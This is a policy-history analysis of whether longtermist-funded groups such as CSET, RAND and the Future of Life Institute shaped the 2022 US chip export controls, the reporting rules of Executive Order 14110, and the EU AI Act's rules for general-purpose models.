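People from a longtermist-funded organization published a plan for controls and then held the offices that carried out such a plan. Several former officials told The Wire China that Chhabra was a key architect of the controls who secured the other departments' cooperation. A former Commerce official said that he "knew exactly what he was doing the day he got in".

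Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) called CSET and the commission the two most influential institutions outside government on this question. He works for another think tank, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate CSET's role. Still, he is attributing influence to them, and his judgment concerns who shaped the thinking rather than what the government would have done without them.

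The disagreement among departments strengthens this case. If everyone had agreed, it would hardly have mattered who ran the NSC's technology directorate. But the Treasury and Commerce had a serious opposing argument, and less committed officials might have lost or compromised. The NSC's supporters could answer the Treasury with research from CSET and the commission that found China would struggle to replace foreign equipment. Chivvis reports the research but does not say that it changed any senior official's mind.

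The reasoning behind the chip ban also shared much with the movement's ideas about AI. Officials in the directorate assumed that AI systems would keep improving rapidly with more computing power, and that small early restrictions would therefore have large effects later. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who considers the NSC's view that advanced chips would drive AI progress "the real cause" of the 2022 controls. Few people in government had studied the link between chips and AI progress before 2021, and Open Philanthropy had funded a center where some of them could study it.

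One theme of *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview from late 2025, is that technical understanding, rather than passion or lobbying, changes chip policy. If that is right, it supports the claim that donors influence policy, since a donor can change policy by paying for technical understanding, without lobbying anyone.

### The case for convergence

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when it issued the rule, instead describes "a continuity of action between Trump One and Biden" in The Wire China's 2026 interview *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He credits Matt Pottinger, Trump's deputy national security adviser, and people around him with stopping the sale of ASML's most advanced machines to China. This is notable because Estevez was a Biden appointee, and officials usually have an interest in claiming a policy as their own.

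Khan and Flynn's own paper supports him. They called the Dutch government's refusal to renew ASML's license "a commendable start to our suggested approach", which shows that the government had begun to restrict equipment before they published.

The military had its own reasons to care about AI chips. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* describes a speech at an Nvidia conference in November 2017, more than a year before CSET opened. The speaker, the Air Force general in charge of the Pentagon's main AI project, said that the department "should not buy another weapons system without AI". His team had found that the Pentagon's ordinary computers could not run modern AI. Estevez, a former defense acquisition official, likewise said he wanted to preserve an American advantage in AI-driven warfare.

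BIS justified the rule partly by China's use of supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Khan and Flynn had also written that supercomputers help in designing both. Anyone making a military case for chip controls would mention weapons design, so this similarity is about as likely if BIS reached the argument independently as if CSET influenced it. Critics nevertheless treat such similarities as evidence of CSET's influence.

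The most senior officials also leaned toward controls. National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan backed the plan throughout. In a September 2022 speech that Steinfeld (2025) quotes, he said export controls could be "a new strategic asset" and over time "degrade" adversaries' battlefield capabilities. Biden told his team to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China more broadly. If Sullivan wanted controls from the start, he probably hired people from CSET partly because they knew how to design them, which would make the appointments a result of the policy as well as a cause of it.

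Pressure from Congress also came from people outside the movement. Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published a review in 2023 that criticized BIS for putting companies' commercial interests ahead of national security. The review came too late to affect the first rule, but it shows that the administration would have faced demands to act if it had waited.

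Belief in imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks, is a less certain example of convergence. Programmable Mutter's *America's Plan to Control Global AI*, written in early 2025, calls the belief quite widespread in the US national security debate. But the belief may have been much rarer in 2021, when the directorate wrote its strategy. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until after the October 2022 rule, though less than eight weeks after it.

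### Tools and chips

The controls on equipment followed most clearly from earlier policy. The government had already blocked China from getting ASML's best machines and added SMIC to the Entity List, and Biden officials began planning wider controls before they took office. They could also draw on a plan published by Khan and Flynn, but the 2022 rule was narrower. Khan and Flynn wanted to deny China photolithography machines that could make chips with features of 45 nanometers or less. The rule set its main threshold for processors at 16 or 14 nanometers, which let China keep importing equipment for older kinds of chips.

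Without CSET, BIS would probably still have imposed countrywide controls on equipment. The chance of this happening by the end of 2023 was, at a rough estimate, 80% to 90%. Officials might have taken longer to identify the machines that China could not replace, or left more gaps in the controls. They would also have needed Japan and the Netherlands, which agreed to join only in January 2023, after the United States had acted. CSET therefore probably improved the design of the equipment controls and perhaps brought them forward by several months.

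The ban on selling AI chips to a whole country had much weaker precedents, since Trump had restricted only particular companies. It also contradicted Khan and Flynn's paper, which on this point was closer to the Treasury's position of keeping China dependent on American technology than to the policy Khan later helped design. Comparing the texts would therefore suggest that CSET had little influence on the chip ban, or even that it lost the argument.

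The people from CSET seem to have changed their minds, or at least their recommendation, once they were in government. Chivvis reports that NSC officials informally consulted leading AI laboratories and came to think that China could match the computing power of newer chips by combining many older ones. If so, the two-generation lead that the commission had recommended would give little protection. In September 2022, Sullivan announced that the United States would instead seek "as large of a lead as possible". Restricting chipmaking equipment also made a chip ban more attractive, because China would find it harder to replace imported chips with its own.

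If longtermist-funded work affected the chip ban, it probably did so through the people it had trained and the importance they gave computing power, rather than through a published proposal. Such influence is harder to prove, but the evidence for it is reasonable. The ban was contested, it rested on a technical forecast that few officials would have made in 2021, and former CSET staff led the directorate that pushed for it.

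Without CSET's alumni, a chip ban would probably still have come within one to three years. ChatGPT soon made the value of AI chips obvious, and Republicans in Congress already wanted stricter controls. The chance of a similar ban without the alumni was perhaps 20% to 40% by October 2022 and 60% to 80% by the end of 2024. These ranges are judgments, and someone who gives more weight to Sullivan's own views could reasonably raise both.

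Acting early had less practical effect than it appears from the dates. Nvidia sold the A800 and H800, modified versions of the A100 and H100, in China until BIS banned them in October 2023. If the government had imposed no chip ban until then, Chinese companies would have had an extra year to buy and stockpile unmodified A100s and H100s. That could matter a good deal to the leading Chinese laboratories, but less than having no ban at all.

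The early work on China also influenced US policy toward Russia. According to The Wire China, Sullivan asked at a party in December 2021 why the United States would not use the measure it was preparing for China on Russia as well. The United States applied that measure, the foreign direct product rule, to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. If CSET's alumni sped up the plan for China, they may have indirectly helped shape the sanctions on Russia.

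### Whether it was a longtermist policy

Longtermist money can contribute to a policy that doesn't serve longtermist aims. Officials defended the chip limits as a way to protect military advantage. Khan and Flynn also cited concerns about surveillance and human rights, but neither they nor the officials presented the controls as protection against an AI that escapes human control.

Outsiders have suggested other aims for the controls. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats them as half of a strategy to reach AGI before China, along with domestic investment. Dean Ball, a lead writer of Trump's 2025 AI plan, told The Wire China that the military explanation was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves" and that the controls were really about economic competition. If Ball is right, the movement's role was even smaller, since many people in Washington want American companies to win.

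Concern about AI risk could also indirectly support the limits, since someone who worries about AI might want American developers far enough ahead that they could slow down for safety. But the directorate's goal of the largest possible lead is hard to reconcile with Open Philanthropy's hope that CSET would make officials less preoccupied with technological superiority. If CSET's alumni helped persuade the government to maximize its lead, the grant influenced policy in a direction that Open Philanthropy had worried about.

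Some critics think the limits made AI more dangerous. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the contest over chips has impeded an international framework for safe AI. An Effective Altruism Forum post about the 2023 Jacobin article also described a conundrum for a movement that wants both safer AI and no conflict between great powers.

Jacobin's wording implies that longtermist beliefs produced the policy, which is a stronger claim than a tie to a longtermist-funded organization. A job at CSET is poor evidence of such beliefs. For example, Kevin Wolf, whom critics also cite, ran export policy at the Commerce Department for seven years before he joined CSET in February 2022. By then the administration's first plan was already complete.

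Open Philanthropy can fairly be said to have helped pay for the expertise behind a national security policy, which probably came earlier and went further as a result. There is little evidence that longtermists as a movement wanted a chip ban, and the center Open Philanthropy funded recommended something milder in its published work.

### The controls since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has revised the limits repeatedly, and the table gives the main changes. People often confuse the limits with the "diffusion" rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which BIS issued in Biden's last week in office. The 2022 rule was aimed mainly at China, while the diffusion rule extended licensing to most of the world and added controls on the weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) of the most advanced closed models.

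| Date | Change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China | In force, with revisions |
| October 2023 | Ban on the A800 and H800; wider reach abroad | In force, with revisions |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more equipment | In force, with revisions |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule for chips and model weights worldwide | Unenforced from May 2025, then repealed |
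| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, instead of presumed refusal | In force |
| November 2026 | Limits on remote access through foreign data centers; licenses for five more countries | In force |

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the diffusion rule, but it only stopped enforcing the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, found that the rule was still legally in effect. BIS formally repealed it in November 2026, according to Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026). The 2022 limits remained in place throughout.

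Trump loosened the limits in practice. In the summer of 2025 he reversed his own administration's ban on selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China, in exchange for 15% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then made sales of the H200 possible, a chip Estevez called "multiples better than the line that we had drawn".

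This happened after the administration had closed the NSC directorate that Chhabra once led. One former official compared the result to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The sequence fits the view that the controls depended on particular people. It also fits the simpler explanation that Trump was willing to trade the controls for other things he wanted from China, and that few advisers of any background could have stopped him.

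Support for the controls continued outside the movement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export-control bills in April 2026. David Feith, whom Trump had appointed to the NSC and then fired, argued for strong controls before a Senate committee in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026). Chhabra, who now works at Anthropic, said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the company emphasizes export controls because hardware will be America's advantage for the next several years.

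The administration tightened the limits again on November 16, 2026. Chinese companies had been using chips they could not import by renting computing power from data centers in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule requires a data center to have licensed chips if it provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Sellers also need licenses to sell chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except to customers headquartered in the United States. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered those five countries unusually likely to let chips be diverted elsewhere.

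The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the rule's text to the NSC and the Treasury, the department that had most opposed the original controls. Officials in the same administration had spent September denouncing effective altruism, so they are unlikely to have acted on the movement's behalf. The rule is good evidence that concern about China can sustain chip controls without the movement. It is weaker evidence about 2022, because closing a gap in an existing ban is easier than imposing the ban.

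## The reporting rules in the 2023 US executive order on AI

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, giving federal agencies many tasks on AI, including some on privacy, civil rights and worker protection. The dispute over longtermist influence concerns section 4, on safety and security. Former CSET staff had worked on the chip limits as government officials. RAND's researchers, however, contributed to section 4 from outside the government, while Open Philanthropy was funding RAND's work on AI. The order is therefore a more direct test than the chip limits of whether a longtermist-funded organization can get its proposals into policy.

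### What section 4 required

The main reporting rule applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defines these as general-purpose models that have at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security (Federal Register, 2023). Its examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

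Companies that were developing such a model, or intended to, had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the training process. They also had to report who held the model's weights, how the holders secured them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. Biden based these requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense.

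Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical definition, the reporting rules covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23.

A second rule covered hardware. Anyone who acquired or possessed a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The rule applied to clusters in a single data center with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Running at that maximum, such a cluster would reach the threshold for models in about 12 days:

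10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs achieve well under the maximum, so a month is more realistic.

The order also required the Commerce Department to propose rules for cloud computing. American providers would have to report foreign customers who used their machines to train a large model, and make sure that foreign resellers checked their customers' identities.

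The last set of provisions concerned companies that make DNA to order, which could unknowingly supply someone building a pathogen. The White House science office had 180 days to write a framework for screening orders and customers. Agencies that fund life-science research would then require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it.

Section 4 did not require anybody to get permission before training or releasing a model. The reporting threshold was also higher than any known model had reached. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that the threshold was meant to capture future systems, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 nobody had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Senator Cruz was therefore wrong to write that section 4 let officials monitor "all companies developing,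 or even considering developing, an AI model".

### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Politico published an article by Brendan Bordelon on RAND's role, which used a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Cruz relied on the article in a September 2024 letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee published, to RAND's president, Jason Matheny. Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged, days before the order was signed, that RAND had helped draft it. He also cited Politico's report that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and his colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4.

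RAND has described its contribution more modestly. According to Cruz's summary, a RAND spokesperson told Politico that the organization had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In 2025 a spokesperson said Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but that RAND's researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it, according to Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force*.

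These accounts are compatible, since Matheny could have told employees about a project he did not work on himself, and a recommendation can take the form of draft text. Matheny had some reason to play up RAND's importance when speaking to his own staff, while the spokespeople had reason to play it down to journalists. RAND's contribution is well established because even the spokespeople acknowledged it, but how much of its wording ended up in the order is uncertain because its drafts are not public.

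The claim became stronger as other outlets repeated it. VentureBeat described RAND's researchers as key influences on the order's requirements. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) stated that RAND's work included "drafting the final documents", which goes well beyond what Cruz said Politico had reported.

Fox also quoted a 2017 talk in which Matheny told an effective altruism audience that even "fairly junior positions" in government can "wield incredible influence". The talk is good evidence of what Matheny hoped effective altruists would achieve in government, but hardly any evidence of who wrote a particular rule six years later.

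Cruz also raised a conflict of interest, writing that Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic. Matheny had already left the trust at the end of 2023, according to a later VentureBeat article, but he was still a member when RAND advised the White House, which is the period that matters. The conflict would be more serious if the rules had favored Anthropic. But they required the company, as one of the few likely to train a model above the threshold, to give the government information about its security and its tests.

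Open Philanthropy's money may have made RAND's work possible, but its October 2023 gift came too late to pay for much of that work. An earlier gift, which Good Ventures dates to April, is the more likely source.

### Alstott's six recommendations

On September 19, 2023, six weeks before the order was signed, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Cruz later claimed that the order "captures all six". The table splits each recommendation into its main parts and compares them with section 4.

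| No. | What Alstott recommended | What section 4 required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Report clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips | Report clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second | Adopted, with a different threshold |
| 1 | Adequate cybersecurity at those clusters | No such duty for cluster owners | Absent |
| 1 | Identity checks on anyone running a very large computation | Checks and reports on foreign cloud customers only | Adopted in part |
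| 2 | Security procedures to stop theft or leaks of powerful models | Developers describe their security; no minimum standard | Adopted in part |
| 2 | A threshold of 10^26 operations | The same figure, for reporting | Adopted |
| 3 | Safety tests before, during and after training | Developers report the results of red-team tests; no schedule | Adopted in part |
| 3 | Independent assessment of each frontier model | None | Absent |
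| 3 | Power to hold back a model that is not safe enough | None | Absent |
| 4 | Legal protection for companies and agencies that share safety problems | None | Absent |
| 5 | Identity checks on buyers of DNA and of synthesis machines | Customer screening, enforced through research funding | Adopted in part |
| 6 | Screen synthetic DNA for dangerous sequences | Screening framework, enforced through research funding | Adopted in part |
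| 6 | Screen every fragment longer than 50 base pairs | No length given | Absent |

Section 4 adopted two of the twelve parts in full and five in part, and omitted the other five. It adopted none of the six recommendations in full. Cruz's claim holds only if an order "captures" a recommendation by dealing with the same subject, and even then the fourth recommendation is missing.

The biggest omission is Alstott's third recommendation, that the government review frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches, with assessments before training, tests at regular intervals and a final review before release. Developers of unsafe models would have had to fix the problems before proceeding. This would have constrained companies far more than anything in section 4, and it was the part of his plan closest to licensing.

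Its absence doesn't prove that the White House rejected RAND's advice. The Defense Production Act could plausibly support a demand for information, but a power to block the release of a model would probably have needed a new law. Alstott was addressing senators, who could pass one, and his written advice to the White House may have been narrower.

The 50-base-pair threshold entered federal policy in April 2024, when the science office published the screening framework that the order called for. The framework told suppliers to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides at first, and of at least 50 from October 2026. Comparing Alstott's plan with the order's text alone therefore slightly understates how much of the plan the administration accepted, though officials may have got the figure elsewhere.

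Only one number, 10^26 operations, appears in both documents, which is less overlap than Cruz's letter suggests. Alstott also gave 10,000 chips and 50 base pairs, and the reporting rules also contain 10^23, 10^20 and the networking speed.

The cluster thresholds also differ widely in practice. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of the time, performs about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly used for training. Ten thousand of them would reach 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold. Counting faster, less precise operations raises that to about a fifth. Either way, the order did not require owners to report some clusters that Alstott wanted reported.

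### Where the 10^26 figure came from

RAND suggested related measures before it published a numerical threshold. Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, told senators in March that the government should consider tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He also suggested considering a regulatory framework for AI but named no threshold.

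In his September testimony, Alstott suggested that security rules could apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which he described as "several times larger than any AI system made before". The order uses the same figure without explaining it. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary because developers can train capable models with much less computing power.

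Alstott's description suggests how somebody could have chosen the number without RAND. *Data-Centric AI Governance* cites an estimate that OpenAI used 2.2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the most capable model of 2023. A threshold of 10^25 would have covered GPT-4, and 10^27 would have been about 45 times the number of operations used to train it. An official who wanted a round number just above what existing models had used would probably have chosen 10^26.

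The White House had already drawn such a line in words in July 2023, when seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the administration. The text limited several of the commitments to models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. A threshold of 10^26 operations is a natural way to express that limit as a number.

The match is weak evidence that RAND supplied the figure, perhaps twice as likely if it did as if officials chose the number themselves. Politico's report about the drafts is better evidence. According to that report, the person who gave the figure to the Senate was also sending text to the White House for the section in which it appeared. RAND more likely than not at least proposed or endorsed 10^26 before the signing.

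The testimony doesn't show who proposed the figure first. Alstott had worked at the White House science office and the National Security Council before joining RAND, so he knew the institutions preparing the order. He may have told the Senate what he had already recommended in private, or repeated a figure from a government draft he had seen. He and the drafters could also both have taken it from researchers discussing thresholds at the time. The biological threshold and the networking speed do not appear in his testimony, so the drafters must have had at least one other source for those, possibly unpublished advice from RAND.

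### What else could explain the rules

The White House was working on the order at least 60 days before Alstott testified. Its July 21 fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), said the administration was "currently developing an executive order". The testimony therefore did not cause the order, and Cruz's comparison of the two texts may have the direction of influence backward.

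The dates still do not rule out earlier advice from RAND. Matheny had asked for hardware tracking in March, and Alstott was showing congressional staff a licensing proposal by April. If the cluster rule came from RAND, it probably came through contacts like these and the written drafts, and the Senate hearing probably played little part.

#### The companies' commitments

The July commitments explain much of what developers had to report. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, and to share information about risks with governments. They also promised to invest in cybersecurity to protect unreleased model weights. Boak and O'Brien (2023) reported in *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* that the order built on these commitments.

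The commitments and the order are especially close in the dangers they list for testing. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) quotes a commitment to test for misuse and for national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". The commitments' detailed text adds models' use of tools and their ability to copy themselves. Section 4 of the order called for companies' test results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence events, and self-replication. Alstott's testimony mentions neither tool use nor self-replication, so the drafters of this passage probably worked from the commitments, or from the same source as the commitments.

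Longtermist-funded work could still have affected this passage through the companies, which would be different from RAND writing the rule. In 2023, most of the people who worried about AI systems copying themselves were researchers concerned with losing control of AI, and some of them worked at the companies or tested models for them.

The commitments did not include a compute threshold, reports on computing clusters, checks on foreign cloud customers or DNA screening, so the drafters needed other sources for these.

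#### Older policies

The 2023 order's rules on cloud customers built on Executive Order 13984, which Donald Trump signed on January 19, 2021, his last full day in office. To stop foreign hackers from renting American computers, it required the Commerce Department to propose rules making American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Section 4 of the 2023 order cites it repeatedly and borrows its definitions. The 2023 order added the duty to report customers who trained large AI models.

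The health department had published voluntary screening guidance for DNA suppliers even earlier, in 2010, and the order required the science office to incorporate existing guidance. Alstott's DNA proposals were therefore partly about strengthening screening that the government already recommended.

#### What moved the president

Biden had his own reasons to act on AI. He thought the government had reacted too late to social media, and his chief of staff, Jeff Zients, recalled him saying that it could not "move at a normal government pace" on AI. Boak and O'Brien report that his cabinet and his science advisers each discussed AI at two meetings, and that he questioned technology executives and civil society advocates about it several times.

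Bruce Reed, President Biden's deputy chief of staff, said that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard software clone a voice from three seconds of speech. Biden also watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The film opened on July 12, when work on the order was probably under way. Reed told reporters that the president was alarmed before he saw it, according to Fortune (2023).

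These experiences help explain why Biden issued the order and why it included labels for AI-generated content. Boak and O'Brien write that false images and sounds led Biden to make labeling a priority. The reporting on his own concerns makes it implausible that labeling was another success for RAND, even though Matheny had also recommended watermarking in his March testimony.

A president's concern about fake pictures of a dog creates demand for proposals, but it does not determine details such as a rule about clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The people who supply the proposals can have a large effect on those details. RAND's statement that it was answering requests from policymakers is consistent with this.

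#### Other groups and officials

Unions and civil rights groups pressed the White House hard to address harms that AI was already causing. The American Civil Liberties Union was among those that met with officials. These groups' demands match the order's provisions on discrimination and workers better than they match section 4. The order addressed these harms as well as longtermist concerns, which offers some reassurance to critics who feared that longtermists would crowd out attention to present harms.

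People in the industry also supported oversight of frontier models, including Sam Altman, who had urged Congress in May to adopt licensing. Even without RAND's advice, the White House would have heard similar ideas from him, though perhaps not workable definitions.

Some officials who received RAND's advice had their own ties to longtermist-funded organizations. Ben Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was by then the White House's special adviser on AI. He may have wanted rules based on computing power whether or not RAND suggested them. If so, RAND had less influence on the order and Open Philanthropy's earlier grants to CSET had more, so the movement's total influence could be larger than RAND's.

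### How much difference RAND made

Biden would almost certainly have signed an AI order without RAND, so any effect RAND had was on the contents of section 4. The table gives rough estimates of the chance that the order would have contained similar provisions if RAND had not advised the White House. These estimates are judgments based on the evidence above, and a single draft with a date on it could change them a great deal.

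| Provision | Main reason to credit RAND | Main rival explanation | Chance without RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on model security and tests | Its reported drafts of section 4 | The companies' July commitments | 65–85% |
| Threshold of 10^26 operations | Same figure in Alstott's testimony | Next power of ten above GPT-4 | 35–60% |
| Reports on computing clusters | Matheny's March request to track hardware | Officials already interested in computing power | 30–55% |
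| Checks on foreign cloud customers | Alstott's first recommendation | Trump's 2021 order | 70–90% |
| DNA screening | Alstott's last two recommendations | Federal guidance since 2010 | 60–80% |

The estimate is lowest for clusters because the cluster rule had no obvious predecessor in the commitments or in earlier orders. Officials had learned from the chip limits to think about computing power as a national security matter, but those limits concerned China, and few people outside longtermist-funded organizations and the AI laboratories were proposing to track large clusters inside the United States. The order's threshold differs from the one in Alstott's public proposal, which is evidence that officials did not simply copy the proposal, but weaker evidence that they did not take the general idea from RAND.

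Suppose RAND's help raised the chance of a cluster rule from 40% to 80%. RAND would then have made the difference in half of the cases in which such a rule appeared. If its help raised the chance of the cloud rules from 80% to 90%, it would have made the difference in only one case in nine. Saying that RAND "wrote" section 4, or that it merely offered recommendations, hides this variation.

Cruz went further and argued that the order would protect "powerful and established AI companies". That criticism applies more to licensing than to these reporting rules, which burdened only the largest developers. The independent reviews that Alstott proposed could have protected incumbents by making it slower and riskier for challengers to release models, but the White House left the reviews out of the order.

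### What happened to the rules

The Commerce Department never turned the interim reporting duties into a permanent regulation. It proposed rules for cloud providers in January 2024. In September, after a pilot survey of companies, its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters report every quarter. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. Neither rule was final when Trump returned to office.

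Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after Biden signed it. According to a note in the U.S. Code, he did so through Executive Order 14148. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) instead attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump issued three days later to set out his own AI policy.

The same paper argues that the order set an important precedent by showing that the government could administer reporting based on computing power. This is too generous, because although the government began collecting information, by mid-2024 it had no permanent rule and no officially reported model above the threshold. The paper also acknowledges that nobody has tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if companies tried to evade the rules.

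The 10^26 threshold outlasted the reporting rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security used it in the January 2025 diffusion rule, which the bureau later repealed, to decide which model weights needed an export license. California and New York used it in their laws on frontier models. Pillsbury (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so the threshold may not last in those states.

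Federal support for DNA screening also continued after the order ended. In May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace the science office's framework, and his AI Action Plan that July called for federally funded institutions to use DNA suppliers that screen sequences and customers. This is close to what section 4 had required and Alstott had recommended. As with the chip controls, support from an administration hostile to effective altruism strengthens the case that officials would have adopted this policy without RAND.

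Voluntary government testing of models also continued. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces the Commerce Department's agreements with AI developers to the Biden administration, which set up the testing to mirror the British approach. The center in charge is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence.

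By the spring of 2026, Trump officials were considering oversight they had once rejected. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes a report that the options included a formal government review of new models. In May, Goldman (2026) wrote in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* that the team was about to adopt many of Biden's policies.

The order that Trump signed on June 2 has a similar purpose to Biden's but works differently. Companies may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before its wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The Treasury and two security agencies decide which models qualify, using classified tests of how well they can carry out cyberattacks (McDermott, *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*,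 2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the final text rules out mandatory licensing or advance approval, although some officials had compared the plan to a Food and Drug Administration for AI. In August, Tucker found that many details of the new process were confidential (*The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, 2026).

Trump's officials thus came to want early information about dangerous models, as Biden's had, but they chose to test models' capabilities rather than count the operations used to train them, and they made cooperation voluntary. Their change of course supports the view that the two administrations arrived at testing independently, but it doesn't support the same view of the compute threshold or the cluster reports, the two provisions for which RAND has the strongest claim to credit.

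## The rules for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act

The European Union also adopted a compute threshold and attached heavier duties to it. Under the AI Act, companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US figure, must test it for serious risks, reduce those risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The Act took more than two and a half years to negotiate, and its many drafts show roughly when each idea was added. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act. The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament each adopted a version. The three institutions then negotiated in closed meetings called trilogues. Governments chair the Council in six-month turns, and successive chairs treated general-purpose AI very differently.

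| Date | Draft | Treatment of AI with many uses |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | No rules of its own |
| November 2021 | Slovenian chair of the Council | Exempt unless somebody puts it to a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French chair | Covered, with tailored duties |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | Covered, but the Commission sets the duties later |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Specific duties for all "foundation models" |
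| October 2023 | Spanish chair's plan | Basic duties for all; more for "very capable" models and widely used systems |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for all; more for models with "systemic risk" |

The Commission had proposed to regulate AI by its intended use, with strict rules for high-risk uses such as hiring. A system with no specific purpose would not count as high-risk, so the proposal effectively exempted its developers from several requirements, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. The Slovenian government made this exemption explicit (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). The French government reversed it, arguing in its draft that developers should share responsibility fairly with the companies that build products on their systems (Council of the EU, 2022).

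### What the Future of Life Institute asked for

Elon Musk has backed the Future of Life Institute, and Open Philanthropy funded it until 2018. The institute published its first position paper on the Act in August 2021. Researchers at a Cambridge center for the study of existential risk also responded that month, in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021).

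In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute drafted articles for the law in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act*. The articles would have covered general-purpose systems by default, made developers assess foreseeable misuse, and required an outside body to check each system before sale. Two months later the French draft brought these systems within the law's scope.

The institute's definition of a general-purpose system repeats almost word for word one that the Slovenian government had already published, including a list of examples that runs from image recognition to translation. Comparing the institute's paper only with later drafts could therefore give the false impression that officials had copied the institute's definition.

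The Future of Life Institute openly cited its allies in *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It noted that Axel Voss, a German conservative in the European Parliament, had already suggested a version of coverage by default. It took its main economic argument from ALLAI, an organization that promotes responsible AI, which had warned that small European companies would otherwise carry the whole burden of making other companies' systems comply.

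Brakel and Uuk (2023, *FLI Position Paper*) set out the institute's requests for the trilogues. The table compares the main requests from 2022 and 2023 with the final Act.

| Request | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cover general-purpose AI by default | March 2022 | Adopted |
| Protect whistleblowers | March 2022 | Adopted |
| Independent assessment before release | March 2022 and July 2023 | Absent; developers of the largest models run their own tests |
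| No exemption for developers that rule out high-risk uses | July 2023 | Adopted |
| Assess risks to society as a whole | July 2023 | Adopted for the largest models |
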